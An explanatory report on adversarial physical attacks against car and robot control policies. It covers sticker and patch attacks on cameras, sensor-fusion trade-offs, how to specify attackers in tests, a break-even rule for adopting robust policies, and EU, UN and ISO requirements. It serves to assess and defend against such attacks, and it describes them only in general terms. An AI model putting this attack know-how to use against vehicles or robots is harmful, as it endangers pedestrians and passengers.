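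When a car uses different types of sensor, its robustness depends on how it handles disagreement between them. Suppose an attack fools the camera half the time and the radar independently makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attempt to hide a pedestrian works 0.5 percent of the time, but an attempt to fake one works about half the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding a pedestrian works about half the time and faking one works 0.5 percent of the time. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't protect against both kinds of attack unless the system has another way to tell which sensor is wrong.

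Tracking has a similar weakness, since it protects better against hidden objects than against fake ones. It can also fail against adaptive attacks, such as the stop-sign patterns that Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned around the car's braking distance.

A *safe fallback* is a simple action, such as slowing down or holding an arm still, that the system takes when it detects a problem. The fallback has to start quickly, because the robot arm in Wu and colleagues' experiments usually couldn't recover after two seconds of bad actions.

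The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. Stopping may be right for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can set off the detector, so a car that stops at every alarm may be easier to disable than one with no detector.

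## How should a safety assessment weigh the risk?

A safety assessment should compare the harm that attacks are likely to cause with the harm that a defence would add when there is no attack. This comparison needs an estimate of how often attackers will be present, which developers rarely have. Changing another part of the system may be cheaper than making the policy more robust. An article of European law requires developers to address adversarial inputs, but it does not yet apply and will affect cars only indirectly.

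### What a test should state

Nobody can check a claim that a policy "resists adversarial attacks" without knowing which attacks. Gilmer and colleagues list what a description of the attacker should include: what they want, what they know, what they can change, and whether they act before or after the defender has settled on a model. For a car, the description might go like this:

*The attacker owns a car of the same model but has no access to its software. They put stickers on one stop sign, covering at most a fifth of it. The test car approaches at 25, 30 and 35 mph, by day and by night. The attack succeeds if the car crosses the stop line without stopping.*

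This is a black-box attack with stickers that have to work through a real camera. The test counts missed stop lines instead of misread frames, and it covers several speeds because braking distance affects the result.

Tests like this are scarce. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 237 papers, of which 158 were about computer vision in general and only 79 about autonomous systems. They warn that benchmarks using fixed images rarely capture how an attack affects real-world safety and performance.

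The result should also separate failures by severity. For a car, this could mean counting needless stops, missed stop lines and collisions separately, and recording the speed of each impact. Comparing these counts with those from runs without an attack, and from runs with a random pattern of the same size, shows how many of the failures the attacker caused.

The measured failure rate under attack is usually a minimum, because a better attacker might do more damage. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together found 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported. As a quick check, they suggest comparing how a defence performs against attackers who know the policy's parameters and attackers who don't. The informed attacker can do anything the other can, so a defence that seems to hold up better against the informed attacker probably hasn't been tested properly.

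### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer has to choose between an ordinary policy and a robust one. A "run" is one trip or one task, and q is the share of runs in which someone attacks. The ordinary policy fails at rate a without an attack and at rate b under attack. The robust policy adds L failures per run without an attack and removes G failures per run under attack. The overall failure rates are:

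- ordinary policy: (1 − q)a + qb
- robust policy: (1 − q)(a + L) + q(b − G)

The robust policy has the lower rate when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

q > L / (L + G)

If L is 0.0005, the robust policy fails five more times in 10,000 ordinary runs. If G is 0.4, the robust policy prevents 40 failures in 100 attacked runs. The threshold is then 0.0005/0.4005, or about 0.12 percent (one attacked run in 800). In a million runs at that threshold, the robust policy would prevent about 500 failures and cause about 500 others.

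Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a published example from 2018 that compares three image classifiers. One robust model was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. This implies that for each percentage point the robust model added to the error rate on ordinary images, it cut the error rate on attacked images by about 13 points. A second robust model was more accurate than the first on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended model, but one of the other two always did better, however often attackers were present.

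The same calculation applies to the retrained image encoder that Xu and colleagues tested on a robot policy. The encoder lowered the policy's success rate in ordinary runs by about 1.5 percentage points and raised it by 34 points against their patch, so it would be worth using if attackers were present in more than about 4 percent of runs. The threshold would probably be higher against patches designed for the new encoder.

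Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reach the same kind of rule from the pessimistic assumption that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. They also assume that a robust model is no less accurate under attack than at other times. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth building, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

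They conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, partly because robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. But a one-off training cost matters less when a company spreads it over millions of trips, and a defence that barely reduces ordinary performance can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule weights all failures equally. If a failure under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes L / (L + kG). The table uses the same values of L and G as before.

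| Harm of a failure under attack, compared with an ordinary failure | Threshold | One attacked run in |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 11% | 9 |
| Equal | 0.12% | 800 |
| 100 times | 0.001% | 80,000 |

The top row might describe a prank that makes a delivery robot stop, whereas the robot's ordinary failures sometimes damage property. The bottom row might describe an attacker who waits to act until a mistake would kill someone. Estimates of severity can therefore matter more than the exact success rate of an attack.

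Attackers also respond to the developer's choices. Suppose they put stickers on signs in 0.2 percent of runs, which is above the threshold, so the developer switches to the robust policy. If the attackers then start covering the signs with bags, G falls to zero but the additional ordinary failures remain. Some attackers might instead give up when faced with a robust policy. The developer needs to estimate how often attackers would target each policy in use, and these rates may differ and change over time. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if a company improves only its conventional security.

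The rule also treats 500 failures spread over a year the same as 500 in one afternoon. A pattern that fooled a whole fleet could cause enough crashes at once to overwhelm ambulances and block roads. An assessor might therefore set a separate limit on how many vehicles one pattern could affect before the operator noticed and stopped the fleet.

Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand to put a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If an operator checks 2,400 randomly chosen runs and finds no attack, it can be 95 percent confident that the share was below about 0.125 percent. But this only works if the reviewers can recognise an attack in the recordings, and finding no attacks one year doesn't rule out a campaign the next.

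A defence can also make a policy fail more often when it isn't under attack, and this effect is hard to measure. A few dozen runs will reveal a drop of 40 percentage points in failures under attack. But suppose the defence raises ordinary failures from 10 to 15 in every 10,000 runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the developer would need about 78,000 runs with the defence and as many without it. A small study can therefore miss the extra failures. The ordinary runs should also include moved cameras and changes in lighting, since some defences make policies worse at handling them.

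### Can the design make the attack irrelevant?

The break-even rule compares two policies, but the developer may be able to protect people without changing the policy. Raff and colleagues argue that this is often the better choice, and apply the argument to eight cases of attacks on machine learning. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face recognition system at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. A more robust face recogniser might have helped, but Raff and colleagues suggest having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key to sign with, so that a manipulated face would not be enough.

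Safeguards outside the policy can limit the harm an adversarial perturbation does. If a car has a reliable map of stop signs and uses its camera only to find additional ones, a sticker can't make the car miss a sign that is already on the map. The car would still depend on its camera for a temporary sign at roadworks, and the map wouldn't protect it from a fake sign. If a robot arm works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate, an adversarial patch might ruin its work but would be much less likely to injure anyone. These measures also help when the policy fails without an attacker.

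Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model regularly, such as every quarter, so that attacks designed for the old version work less well. They cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attackers who knew everything about it. Regular retraining has a serious drawback for a car or a surgical robot, because each new version could fail in new ways even without an attack and would need testing again.

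None of the eight cases involved a robot or a vehicle, and one of the exceptions that Raff and colleagues allow may cover many of these machines. They found that robust models were most useful when attackers could get hold of the model, either because it was stolen or because the company distributed it to customers, as with an antivirus program that anyone could install and study. Similarly, an attacker may be able to buy a robot or car that runs its policy on board and experiment on it. Attackers don't need to buy one if the developer built the policy from a public vision-language-action model and changed it only slightly.

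### When does a developer need to consider these attacks?

Physical attacks deserve their own tests when most of the following are true:

- Strangers can put objects, signs or light in the camera's view.
- A few seconds of wrong actions could seriously hurt someone.
- An attacker can practise on the same policy or a close relative of it.
- No safeguard that works independently of the camera would prevent the harm.

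A robotaxi meets the first two conditions. An attacker may find it hard to practise on one, since the company owns the cars. Whether it meets the last condition depends on its other sensors and how it uses them. A home robot that carries hot pans and runs a public model could meet all four. For a sorting arm in a locked warehouse, a short entry in the risk assessment is probably enough, unless stopping the arm would be very expensive.

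An attacker usually has to break into the system to add faint noise over the whole image, so the first priority is to secure the software and the camera's data link. A developer can still use such noise as an easy laboratory test, but shouldn't treat the resulting failure rate as the risk on the road.

After testing for an attack, the developer may decide to train a robust policy, lower the system's speed, or add another sensor, or may find that the existing safeguards are good enough.

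### What does the EU AI Act require?

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect or respond to adversarial inputs ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"). These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article also allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, so they may be able to rely partly on system design.

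Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't specify which attacks developers must test. Developers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage work on benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses machine-learning research to examine the article's legal terms, to help those who write the standards. In *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS gives its own reading of the evidence a developer would need, listing documented stress tests and cybersecurity tests, updated when necessary, and protection against adversarial inputs.

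The article did not yet apply in December 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

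It also lets a company keep selling a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If a robot's maker regularly retrains its policy, this exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The Act largely does not apply directly to cars. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's two main regulations on approving motor vehicles in Section B, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 15 is not among them. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* page shows that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle safety rules for AI components. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* gives a matching clause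 for the main vehicle approval law. Carmakers may therefore eventually face a version of Article 15 through vehicle law, but the Commission has yet to settle the wording.

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery, which includes many factory robots, to Section B as well. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Article 15 would probably apply directly to a surgical robot sold as a medical device, because medical devices remain in Section A.

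### What do vehicle rules and standards require?

Carmakers already have cybersecurity duties under *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and an exhaustive risk assessment of the vehicle. It must put proportionate protections in place and test that they work. The approval authority then tests a vehicle itself, focusing on the risks the assessment rated high. After the cars are sold, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them for attacks and respond within a reasonable time.

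The regulation's definitions and approval conditions do not mention adversarial images. They define a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that the regulation does not list. The security company VicOne says on its *UN R155* page that the listed threats include attacks on a vehicle's sensors, so a pulsing light aimed at a camera seems to be covered. It is less clear whether a sticker on a road sign is covered, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker never touches the car. A cautious manufacturer would include both attacks in its risk assessment.

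Driverless cars will also need a broader safety argument. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules use a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the cars afterwards, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The safety case would be a sensible place to describe the assumed attacker, report the closed-loop results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

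Two international standards offer further guidance, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It has an annex on the implications for machine learning (Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*). ISO 21448 is not a security standard, so it gives developers little reason to estimate how often someone will attack. But if an adversarial test reveals a weakness that glare or a dirty sign could also trigger, the developer would need to investigate those conditions under the standard.

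ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI system. That description does not mention adversarial inputs, but a wrong output caused by a sticker seems to fit it. The standard calls for a convincing argument that no unreasonable risk remains, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its guidance may soon change. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) page lists its status from February 2026 as 90.92, the code for a standard that ISO has decided to revise.
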